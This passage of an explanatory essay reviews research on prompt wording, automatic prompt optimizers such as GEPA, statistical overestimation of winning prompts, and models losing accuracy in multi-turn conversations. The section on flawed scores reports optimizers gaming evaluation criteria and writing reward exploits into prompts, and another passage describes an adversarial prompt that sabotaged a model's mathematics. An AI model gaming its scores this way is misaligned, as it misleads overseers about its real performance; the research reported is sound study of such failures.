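The models tended to fail on the same variants, whereas if each had its own reactions to wording, they should have failed on different ones. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three variants together produced 11. That variant was probably harder to solve. About 73% of all wrong answers in the benchmark came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects, and different wording is unlikely to fix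 that.

A smaller group of errors, about 8% of wrong answers, does involve the text. In these, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. When a request differs from a common one in a single respect, pointing out the difference may help.

As with the LSAT, a setting outside the prompt had a large effect. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for whole families from 35% to 68%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, reasoning helped greatly with mathematics but hardly at all with vision.

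### Small models still change their minds

Wording can still have large effects on small models, which people use because they are cheap or can run on their own computers. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After a model had answered correctly, a follow-up message named a wrong option. Models chose that option 30 percentage points more often on average when the message called it correct than when the message called it a possibility. The difference was 42.5 points with one phrasing of the two messages and 20.1 with another.

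The most extreme result came from Qwen3-8B in Twi, a language of Ghana. Paraphrasing the follow-up message reduced how often the model chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 24 questions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

How a user spreads out a message can also matter. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tried to talk models out of correct answers by contradicting them, insisting and appealing to authority. Qwen 3.5 4B gave in 27.3 points more often when the pressure came step by step than when it came all at once at the end. Larger models resisted better. On 78 questions that three sizes of Qwen had all answered correctly at first, the 9-billion-parameter model gave in 45 points less often than the 2-billion-parameter one.

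Both experiments measure how easily a user can argue a model out of a right answer, which is a harsher test than an ordinary request. Neither shows how the largest models would respond to the same messages. But the results are a reason not to assume that a prompt that works well on a leading model will be equally safe on a small one.

### 132,000 prompts without an answer key

Most of these experiments use questions with one right answer, whereas two good stories or pieces of advice can differ in almost every word. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied a broader mix of tasks. They had a language model write ten new versions of each of 12,000 instructions, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. Some versions were paraphrases. Others added irrelevant background, changed the style, made the request vaguer or introduced errors. Alibaba's Qwen-plus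 answered all the prompts, and a third model scored the answers from 1 to 100.

Instructions with higher average scores also had less variation between versions. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of the relationship follows from arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and one scores 20, that single failure lowers the average and increases the spread. The scale stops at 100, so versions of an instruction that averages 95 can score at most 5 points above that average. The researchers also told the scoring model to use the whole scale and to give different scores to answers that differed only subtly, which probably exaggerated the variation.

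Their second experiment is more useful because it changed the prompts on purpose. The prompts that had scored well and consistently tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast." Xie and colleagues built a program that added these to other prompts, then compared the results on 2,000 samples for each kind of task. "Spread" in the table is the standard deviation of the scores.

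| Task | Average before and after | Spread before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Converting formats | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Health questions | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The spread fell by about 40% for code and by about half for health questions and creative writing. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the user works. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst is equally far below it. For creative writing, the program lowers the expected best of ten from 93 to 79 and raises the expected worst only from 65 to 66, so a writer who generates ten openings and keeps the best one is better off with the original prompt. For code,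 the expected best falls only from 97 to 95 while the expected worst rises from 57 to 71, which is better for someone who can't check every answer.

The program changed the content of prompts as well as their wording. In one example, it turned "Write a python function to sort a list" into a request that named Quicksort, a specific sorting method. Naming the method makes the answers more alike, but the user had not asked for it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from settling questions that the first prompt left open, and a program may settle them differently than the user would.

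### Which advice survives

Advice to include missing information has held up much better than advice about tone. A technical term helps when it narrows down what the user wants, and so does a clear statement of the task or the answer's format. The earlier studies of students and novices also found that results depended on information and stated requirements. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* adds an exception for creative work, where a user may prefer to leave some choices to the model.

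Model makers were slow to drop expert personas. Basil and colleagues note that in December 2025, Google's guide for its Vertex AI platform still listed assigning a role as a best practice. Anthropic's documentation included a template for an "expert AI tax analyst," and OpenAI's developer materials suggested a "world-class Python developer." The experiments give little reason to expect such phrases to improve factual accuracy. But a request for tax advice may not make its subject and the form of its answer as clear as a multiple-choice question does. A role can then provide context or set the tone, and Basil and colleagues acknowledge that personas may be useful for this. Describing the reader and the purpose directly would provide the same information without assigning a role.

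For reasoning models, the reasoning-effort setting has largely replaced the instruction "Think step by step." The phrase can still help a model without built-in reasoning, particularly if the rest of the prompt asks for a short answer. Worked examples have also become less necessary. In their review of the GPT models, Afridi and colleagues conclude that later models may not need carefully crafted examples but can still react to changes in phrasing, requested output format and available tools.

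Correcting typos takes almost no effort, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 suggest it is still worthwhile. With a small model, it also makes sense to test several wordings on the same set of cases before relying on one.

Someone with a single hard question can ask it in a few different ways and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right, though. When Ku asked the leading models each LSAT question five times, a model that missed a question typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

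## Can software do the searching?

A program can easily test several wordings on the same cases, which is tedious to do by hand. A prompt optimizer generates prompts, runs each one on a set of test cases, scores the outputs and keeps the best prompts. This automates the search that people do by hand, but it compares every prompt on the same cases, which most people in the earlier studies did not do.

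The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) is typical. The researchers took 100 to 300 examples with known answers, divided them equally into a training set and a validation set, and kept a separate test set. Their program ran a starting prompt on the training set and collected the examples that the model got wrong. It gave the prompt and these failures to a language model, which wrote revised prompts. The program tested these on the validation set, kept the best and repeated the process up to three times. Only the final prompt was run on the test set.

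The program uses the training cases to generate ideas for revisions and the validation cases to choose which revision to keep. A developer can end the search when the validation score stops rising. But that score is a poor measure of the final prompt, because the program chose the prompt for scoring well on those cases. A fair estimate requires held-out cases that the search did not use.

### From guessing to reading the failures

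Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE (2022), had a language model write candidate instructions from examples of a task and kept the one with the highest score. OPRO (2023) also showed the model earlier prompts and their scores so it could try to improve on them. Another method, ProTeGi, had the model criticize a prompt's failures and used the criticism to guide the next edits, according to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026). DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language model calls, now includes several optimizers. One of them, MIPROv2, writes a fixed set of candidate instructions and uses a statistical method to decide which instructions and worked examples to test together next.

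GEPA, another optimizer available in DSPy, is the usual standard of comparison in 2026. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that a score alone wastes most of the information in a failed run. If a program written by a model doesn't compile, the score is zero, but the compiler's error message describes the problem. GEPA therefore collects such text along with the score. The search works as follows:

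1. Set aside some examples for validation, and score the starting prompt on each of them.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates. If the system uses several prompts in sequence, take turns revising them.
3. Run the system on a few training cases. Record its inputs, reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any written feedback, such as error messages or the requirements it failed to meet.
4. Show a language model the current prompt and these records, and ask it to diagnose the failures and write a better prompt.
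5. Run the new prompt on the same few cases, and discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
6. If the score has improved, add the prompt to the pool and score it on every validation case.
7. Return to step 2 until the allowed number of runs is used up, then choose the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The choice in step 2 depends on individual cases as well as averages. Suppose three prompts have these invented results on four validation cases.

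| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Prompt B | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Prompt C | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every case and better on one. A is among the best on three cases and B on two, so GEPA picks A to revise with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would work only on A and never build on whatever makes B succeed on case 4. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

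Agrawal and colleagues tested the whole method on six tasks, including competition mathematics, following precise instructions and answering questions that require several documents.

| Average score on six tasks | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8% | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 54.9% | 65.2% |

GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 runs per task, with an average of 3,936. Most of these were for validation, and it needed only 79 to 737 training runs to reach its best result. Training Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to earn higher scores, took 24,000 runs per task and reached an average of 48.9%.

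The largest gain for GPT-4.1 mini, from 38% to 69%, came on HotpotQA, where the system has to search for documents twice before it answers. The starting prompt for the second search just named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region. The starting prompts were so bare that much of the improvement may have come from describing the task properly, which a careful person could also have done.

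### The luck of the winner

The highest score in a search tends to overstate how well the winning prompt works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program tests 20 candidate prompts on 50 cases each, and that all 20 have a true success rate of 70%. If their results are independent, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 82%, and there is an 81% chance that at least one prompt reaches 80%. The program will seem to have found an improvement of 12 points when there is none. If the developer then runs the winner on 200 held-out cases, it will score about 70%, give or take 3 points.

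When the candidates really differ, the search does find a better prompt but still exaggerates how much better it is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will pass to its offspring. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates and e is the standard deviation due to luck, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

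s² / (s² + e²).

If 20 candidate prompts have true success rates that average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck on a 50-case test adds an error with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the best scorer will get about 85% on the test but only about 76% on new cases. Only 37% of its lead over the average carries over. These estimates assume that both the true rates and the luck follow bell curves.

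Hu and Tang measured how much GEPA's validation scores exaggerate performance. They gave GEPA only 16 validation cases, then scored the prompts it chose on 600 held-out cases, using Qwen3.5-4B as the task model.

| Task | Gain on validation cases | Gain on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 |
| Classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
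| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation cases, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set didn't help GEPA find better prompts, even when Hu and Tang allowed more runs, because the smaller set left far more of the runs for trying new prompts. MIPROv2 chose from much the same instructions with either set, and the larger one raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

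Testing prompts on a modest number of unused cases removes most of the exaggeration in the estimated gain. In simpler loops that rewrote a prompt using 16 cases, Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts on 64 unused cases, which took 128 runs. The estimated gain became correct on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains developers hope to find, so confirming a small improvement takes several hundred cases.

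Sometimes the whole gain could be due to chance. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments about eight groups of people and measured accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. The best prompt improved this by 1.9 points. If none of the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, the best would still have appeared to gain 2.7 points on average.

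Unrepresentative validation cases cause a similar problem. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reports a prompt for following precise instructions that scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test set, a gap of 45 points. Chen attributes such gaps to the winner's luck, but choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts on 30 cases would typically account for only about 17 of those points, so the validation cases were probably easier as well. In another experiment, on competition mathematics, using the first 15 validation problems instead of a random 15 led to a prompt that scored 9 points lower on the test.

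### Captain's log

The best-known odd prompt from an optimizer comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024). Battle and Gollapudi, then at VMware, first measured the effect of encouragement. They combined openings such as "You are an expert mathematician," short task descriptions, and endings such as "This will be fun!" into 60 messages. They tried these on three open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using the first 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions of a school mathematics test. No message was best in every case. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the largest model, Llama2-70B, did best with no message.

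Battle and Gollapudi then had each model write its own prompts through a DSPy optimizer, using separate sets of questions of the same sizes. The highest-scoring prompt that Llama2-70B wrote for 50 questions addressed the model as a starship crew, "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence," and made its answer begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate." They wrote that anyone shown such prompts without their scores might have expected them to fail. They concluded that optimized prompts worked better than their handwritten ones, and advised against tuning prompts by hand for models with more than 7 billion parameters.

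Battle and Gollapudi's figures give little reason to think that *Star Trek* helps with arithmetic. The prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions used to optimize it and 52% on 50 others, where the same model scored 60% with no added message. They ranked the prompts by their average score over both sets, which includes the questions used to choose them. On the other questions alone, the optimized prompts did better than no message in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and question count, tied in 3 and did worse in 6. The smaller sets are part of the larger ones and some contain only 10 questions, so this doesn't mean that the optimized prompts did harm.

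The experiment is therefore weak evidence that human intuition about prompts is wrong, since people may have been right to expect that a starship captain would not help. When many prompts work about equally well, luck decides which one scores highest, and that prompt can contain anything. Agrawal and colleagues provide a better example of an effect that people would struggle to foresee. They reversed GEPA's goal, so that it searched for additions that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without changing the task. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It cut accuracy from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most answers by copying the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of replacing it with a number.

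### Simpler, smarter or unnecessary

Researchers in newer work disagree about how elaborate an optimizer needs to be. Chen returned to a simple search, close to APE, that doesn't analyze failures. A model sees a few random examples and writes a prompt, and the program keeps the prompt if it beats the best so far in validation. On GPT-4.1 mini, this matched GEPA's average of 61.1% over the six tasks, using 1,761 runs per task instead of 3,936 and costing $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA, where a failure can occur at any of several steps, while the simple search did better at following instructions and protecting private information. Most of these figures come from single searches, so smaller differences could be luck.

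In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the whole search to an agent. It had tools for running a prompt on chosen cases, getting a validation score and analyzing the results in Python, and it decided what to test and when to go back to an earlier version. At the end, it reviewed the full history and chose a prompt, instead of automatically taking the one with the highest validation score. With the same number of task-model runs as GEPA, it did better on all four tasks, though by less than 2 points on three of them. On the fourth, a set of software tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.0, the starting prompt scored 35.6%, GEPA's 42.2% and the agent's 53.3%. Each search cost less than $20.

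A model can also be trained to write prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) did this with a model of 9 billion parameters. The model saw ten attempts at a task by a second model, each marked right or wrong, then wrote a prompt and was rewarded according to how well the second model did with it. On a set of puzzles, the second model's accuracy was 51.6% with the trained model's prompts, 44.8% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. The trained model also beat both of them, and GEPA, on a set of hard reasoning problems, but Claude Opus 5 wrote better prompts for planning how to stack blocks. The second model was fairly small and ran at low reasoning effort, which left plenty of room for improvement.

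Strong reasoning models leave less room for optimizers to improve accuracy. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tried four kinds of optimizer on Qwen3.8-flash and found no significant gain in accuracy. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting any revisions. Yang and Li argue that a prompt can correct a misunderstood format or instruction but can't supply missing knowledge or make room for an answer that a length limit cuts off. Many of their comparisons used only 20 held-out examples, so they could have missed modest gains. Still, the result is consistent with the LSAT experiment, where wording had small effects on the strongest models.

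A search can also produce a worse prompt than the original. One of Yang and Li's methods started from general rules about what the model needed. On a financial analysis task where the original prompt scored 0.67, its final prompt scored below 0.15 in three of five runs. A developer should therefore always test the original prompt alongside the one the search selects.

### What the score leaves out

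An optimizer can only improve what its score measures. To use one on the toast for Taylor, someone would have to decide what makes a good toast and turn that into a test, which is the part the user found hard. GEPA can also learn from people's written comments on outputs, so the user doesn't have to reduce every preference to a number, but someone still has to judge the outputs.

A flawed score causes a different problem, because the search will exploit any flaw that raises the score. Yang and Li found an apparent case when they ran GEPA on the financial analysis task with GPT-6. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.84, but the new prompt contained some of the scoring rules, which GEPA had inferred from the feedback on failures. Deleting them lowered the score by 0.035, a quarter of the gain. Whether this counts as cheating depends on whether the company really wants summaries in the format that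 the scoring program checks for. If it does, the optimizer has added a requirement that was missing from the original prompt. But if the format was chosen only because it was convenient to check, the added rules raise the score while making the summaries worse for the user.

Such tricks are at least visible in the prompt. Researchers in the AI safety program MATS ran GEPA on tasks with scores that a model could exploit, and the optimized prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those passages preserved the legitimate gains. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* explains that GEPA has to write whatever strategy it learns into the prompt, whereas ordinary training would hide it in the model's parameters. But this helps only if somebody reads the prompt, and optimizers can make prompts tediously long. *PREFPO* reports that existing methods produced prompts up to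 14.7 times as long as the originals. It also reports that TextGrad, another optimizer, gamed the evaluation criteria at a rate of 86%, compared with 37% for the paper's own method.

The developer may also have to repeat the search for another task or model. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds that a prompt optimized for one benchmark often loses its advantage on another. The evidence on changing models is mixed. GEPA prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B improved GPT-4.1 mini by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini itself. The prompt writer trained by Singhal and colleagues improved a larger model from the same family by 12.3 points, but lowered the average scores of GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 by 2 to 3 points. In Marchenko and Somov's tests, four prompts significantly helped the worst-off group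 with one model, but none of them helped with either of two others. The optimizer may also need to change with the model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), most of the eight models improved with at least one optimizer, but the best optimizer differed between models.

### A thousand runs for one prompt

The price of a search matters little to a company that will use the prompt many times. A $10 search spread over 100,000 customer requests adds a hundredth of a cent to each. The length of the winning prompt can matter more, because the company pays for those tokens with every request. Chen's prompts for HotpotQA totaled 591 tokens and GEPA's totaled 2,105, a difference of about 1.5 billion tokens over a million requests.

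For someone who wants one picture or one letter, the same $10 would be a lot, and collecting 50 test cases would take longer than revising the prompt by hand. An image service can rewrite a prompt without being asked, as DALL-E 3 did, but it has no test for what that user wants.

Few developers used optimizers in 2025, even for prompts they reused constantly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed the makers of 53 deployed agents. Only 9% used a prompt optimizer, while 79% wrote prompts by hand, sometimes with a language model's help. Of 20 teams interviewed in more depth, one had explored automated optimization. The practitioners preferred methods they could understand and control, and that let them make changes quickly. Some may also have lacked a good set of test cases, since building one takes far more work than starting the optimizer. A team that has test cases can also use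 them to compare handwritten prompts, and may find that it doesn't need the optimizer.

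## Is the text prompt a poor user interface?

Prompt optimizers can help developers who use a prompt thousands of times, but someone who wants one letter or one picture still has to fill an empty text box. Some researchers think the box itself is the problem. Morris (2024), a computer scientist who works on both AI and human-computer interaction, wants prompting gone "as quickly as possible." In her Communications of the ACM article *Prompting Considered Harmful*, she argues that prompting was essentially a way for engineers to test and debug models before it became the public's main way of using them.

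Morris's first objection is that prompts only resemble natural language. When people talk, they work out what the other person means from tone and context as well as words, and they ask when something is unclear. Many successful prompts are unlike anything a person would say. One of her examples, for an image model, starts with "Photo of a white fender Stratocaster" and continues with double colons, weights and version codes. Small changes in spelling or punctuation, which a human reader would ignore, can change the output. Morris thinks this confuses ordinary users, and as evidence she cites the trade in ready-made prompts and the services that rewrite what users type.

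Later evidence partly supports her. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference to the strongest models on the law school test, but typing errors still lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Hidden rewriting was a problem for people who used DALL-E 3 to copy a picture, but not for those who designed logos.

### Reporting only the prompt that worked

Her second objection concerns a research practice she calls "prompt-hacking." It resembles p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In prompt-hacking, researchers try dozens or hundreds of prompts and report the one that worked without mentioning the failures. Morris also uses the term when researchers don't check whether slight variations of the prompt, other models or repeated runs give the same result. Researchers may do this without bad intentions, or without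 realizing it.

The best of many prompts may score well only by chance, as in an optimizer's search. If a technique has no effect and a researcher tests it with 20 different prompts at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a significant effect is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, provided the results are independent. A reader who doesn't know about the other 19 prompts can't correct for this.

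Morris proposes that journals and conferences require researchers to report their exact prompts, how they produced them, which other prompts they tried, and why they discarded those. She also suggests repeating important experiments, and perhaps having researchers register their prompts in advance, as psychologists do with hypotheses.

She does not estimate how common prompt-hacking is, and one purpose of the repeated experiments would be to find out. But the reporting rules would take researchers little effort, and readers need to know how many prompts were discarded to judge whether luck could explain a result. Replacing the text prompt would not solve the problem, because a researcher who could adjust a model only with sliders could still report just the one setting that worked.

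### A fad of the early 2020s?

Morris predicted that in a few years people would look back on prompting as "a fad of the early 2020s." So far, the prediction has been wrong about text boxes. More than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week in November 2026. Programmers still type their requests, although the software does more with each one. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work" in November 2025.

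But Morris distinguishes prompting from true natural language, one of the replacements she considers desirable, because natural language is expressive and needs no learning. Her forecast has held up better if the fad was the special wording. Expert personas and "Think step by step" now do little to improve the accuracy of leading models, and people increasingly describe what they want in ordinary sentences. But the Copilot users interviewed in 2026 had conflicting theories about how to write a prompt, which suggests that typing to a model still does not feel like talking to a person.

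### Unpredictable people

Agrawala calls an interface terrible if users can't predict what their input will do, whether they type it or not. One reply is that people are unpredictable too. Someone who hires an illustrator can't foresee the drawing either, and few would fault the illustrator for that.

Agrawala accepts that human collaborators are unpredictable but argues that they cope by building a shared understanding of what their words mean and by correcting mistakes through conversation. If a client asks for a gloomy church and the illustrator draws a ruin, the client can explain that the building should be intact. The illustrator will then normally redraw the building intact, keep the gloom, and remember the correction next time.

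This makes conversation an obvious remedy, and chatbots already offer it. A user can begin with a rough request and add details as they become relevant. Whether that works depends on how well models combine information from several messages.

### Jay's snowballs

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same information either all at once or a little at a time. In one problem, the models had to work out how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains a net 12 an hour and needs five hours.

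The researchers split each task into pieces. The first piece stated the general goal ("How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"), and each of the others added a detail. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. If the detail about melting came last, the model being tested could already have divided 60 by 20 and answered three hours, and it would then have to abandon that answer.

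The experiment covered 600 tasks of six kinds, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. With 15 models and ten runs of each version, it produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages. Models given the same pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score, so the change in wording explains little of the loss.

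Two models also did some of the tasks with reminders. These are GPT-4o's average scores on four kinds of task:

| How GPT-4o received the information | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message listing them all | 76.6 |

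In the last row, the final message contained everything the model needed, in much the same form as the list in the second row, yet the score was 14 points lower. The earlier conversation must have caused the drop.

Laban and colleagues identified several behaviors that could explain this. Models tended to give a complete answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on that answer even when it was wrong. They gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. They also wrote long replies, which introduced more assumptions that they could then treat as the user's requirements. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their replies were about a third longer.

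Translation was an exception. GPT-4o translated a German document no worse when it received two sentences at a time than when it received the whole text. Each new sentence only added to the translation, whereas the detail about Jay's snowballs melting changed the answer.

### Able but unreliable

The researchers also asked whether models became less capable in conversation or just less consistent. For each task they took the scores S from ten runs and calculated

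A = 90th percentile of S

U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

Aptitude (A) measures how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability (U) is the gap between its best and worst runs. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%.

These measures make the contrast look sharper than it is. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, scored 0 or 100. On these tasks, a model that succeeds in anywhere from two to eight of its ten runs gets the highest possible score for both aptitude and unreliability, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither number. Still, the result means that models can often complete the task in conversation and that another try may succeed.

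Lowering the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability on complete requests from 17.8 to 2.8, but its unreliability in conversation stayed around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A single different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong. They suggest asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and then pasting the result into the new chat. This works, but it returns the user to a single complete prompt.

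The simulated user also supplied each new detail without pointing out the model's mistakes. A person might have said, "You forgot about the melting." The experiment therefore tests whether models can combine information, but it is weak evidence about whether users can repair mistakes. In other ways the simulation favored the models. The user never changed its mind and always eventually gave all the necessary information. In the ICLR conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that they also scored each conversation by its best answer, not its last. They believe real losses are larger, but real users who notice and correct errors could reduce them. ICLR (2026) gave the paper an outstanding paper award.

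### Do newer models still get lost?

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested newer models in early 2026, the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Python coding improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

In September, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger set of results, from five models given 627 tasks of the same six kinds. All five did worse when the information came in pieces.

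| Model | Loss in conversation, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These losses are not directly comparable with those from 2025. GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, and its average loss over the six kinds of task was about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second. The later experiment used a temperature of zero and differed in other details, so part of the apparent progress comes from changes to the test. It is safer to compare models within the table, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. That is a modest gain for two years in which models improved greatly at most other things.

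Letting the model search for information doesn't solve the problem either. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models on 750 questions that require combining several facts, mostly with systems that searched a collection of documents before each reply. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations, revealing the question a piece at a time lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average, even when each search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Unreliability rose by 47%. Sometimes the search failed because a conversational clue made a poor query. In other cases the system found the right documents but the model failed to combine the facts.

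Repeating the earlier clues almost eliminated the loss for some of the search systems, a better result than GPT-4o achieved with reminders. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most in conversation, so a company that compares products using complete questions could choose the wrong one.

Medical conversations show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence that conversation itself causes the decline, because follow-up questions may be harder and the study didn't test asking everything at once. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

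### When the model's own words get in the way

Li and colleagues tested how much a model's earlier replies harm its final answer. In finished conversations, they replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. If the earlier replies were the whole problem, this should have fixed most of the failures.

It raised the average score by only 2.7 points. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of those results would probably have changed on any second attempt. Scores rose by 22 points when the model wrote commands for other software but fell by 13 points when it wrote a program, perhaps because the earlier code had given it something useful to build on.

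Starting a new conversation can therefore throw away good work along with bad. The loss may be small for everyday questions. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) finds that in real conversations, models often answer about as well without seeing their earlier replies, partly because many follow-up messages contain enough information to be answered on their own.

Training can remove much of the weakness. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher saw the complete request, while the student saw the same information spread over several messages and learned to respond as the teacher did. After training, small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The models must already have had the ability, since a model can't teach itself an ability it lacks.

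This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the problem is a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of capability. Under either explanation, the text is not the cause, because the user in these experiments typed the same information in both cases and a better-trained model could use it.

### Buttons that write prompts

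Menus and templates address a different complaint, that an empty text box doesn't show users what is possible. In *Natural language is the lazy user interface* (2023), Henley objects that chatbots leave users to work out what to ask, when and how, although they "may not know what they don't know." Henley would keep text as one option but have the software suggest next steps, adapt its toolbar to the task and let users point at things. The Communications of the ACM article also recommends menus and templates for some users, because recognizing an option is easier than recalling one. A template did guide the educators who built chatbots, although some left its blanks unfilled.

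A system can combine buttons with text. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer on top of ChatGPT that follows the principles of direct manipulation. In this style, which most graphical software uses, the object being edited stays visible, users act on it by pointing and clicking, and they can quickly undo each step.

A writer who uses ChatGPT to replace the word "ran" in a story has to say which "ran" to change, ask for a synonym and tell the model to leave everything else alone. In DirectGPT, the writer selects the word and types "synonym." The program turns this into a full prompt for the model and makes sure only the selected word changes. It then adds a "synonym" button to the toolbar, so the next replacement needs no typing. In a drawing, the user can type "draw a black line from here to there" and drag a petal onto "here" and a point on the canvas onto "there."

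Participants who edited text, code and drawings were 50% faster with DirectGPT than with ChatGPT and 25% more successful. They used half as many prompts, and their prompts were 72% shorter, so they typed about a seventh as much (0.5 × 0.28). The tasks were specific, local edits, where pointing has the greatest advantage. The experiment is weaker evidence about asking for a first draft, when there is nothing on the screen to point at.

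The toolbar also avoids a common weakness of menus, which is that a designer normally has to decide in advance what the buttons will do. Its buttons came from requests the user had typed.

### A pose instead of a paragraph

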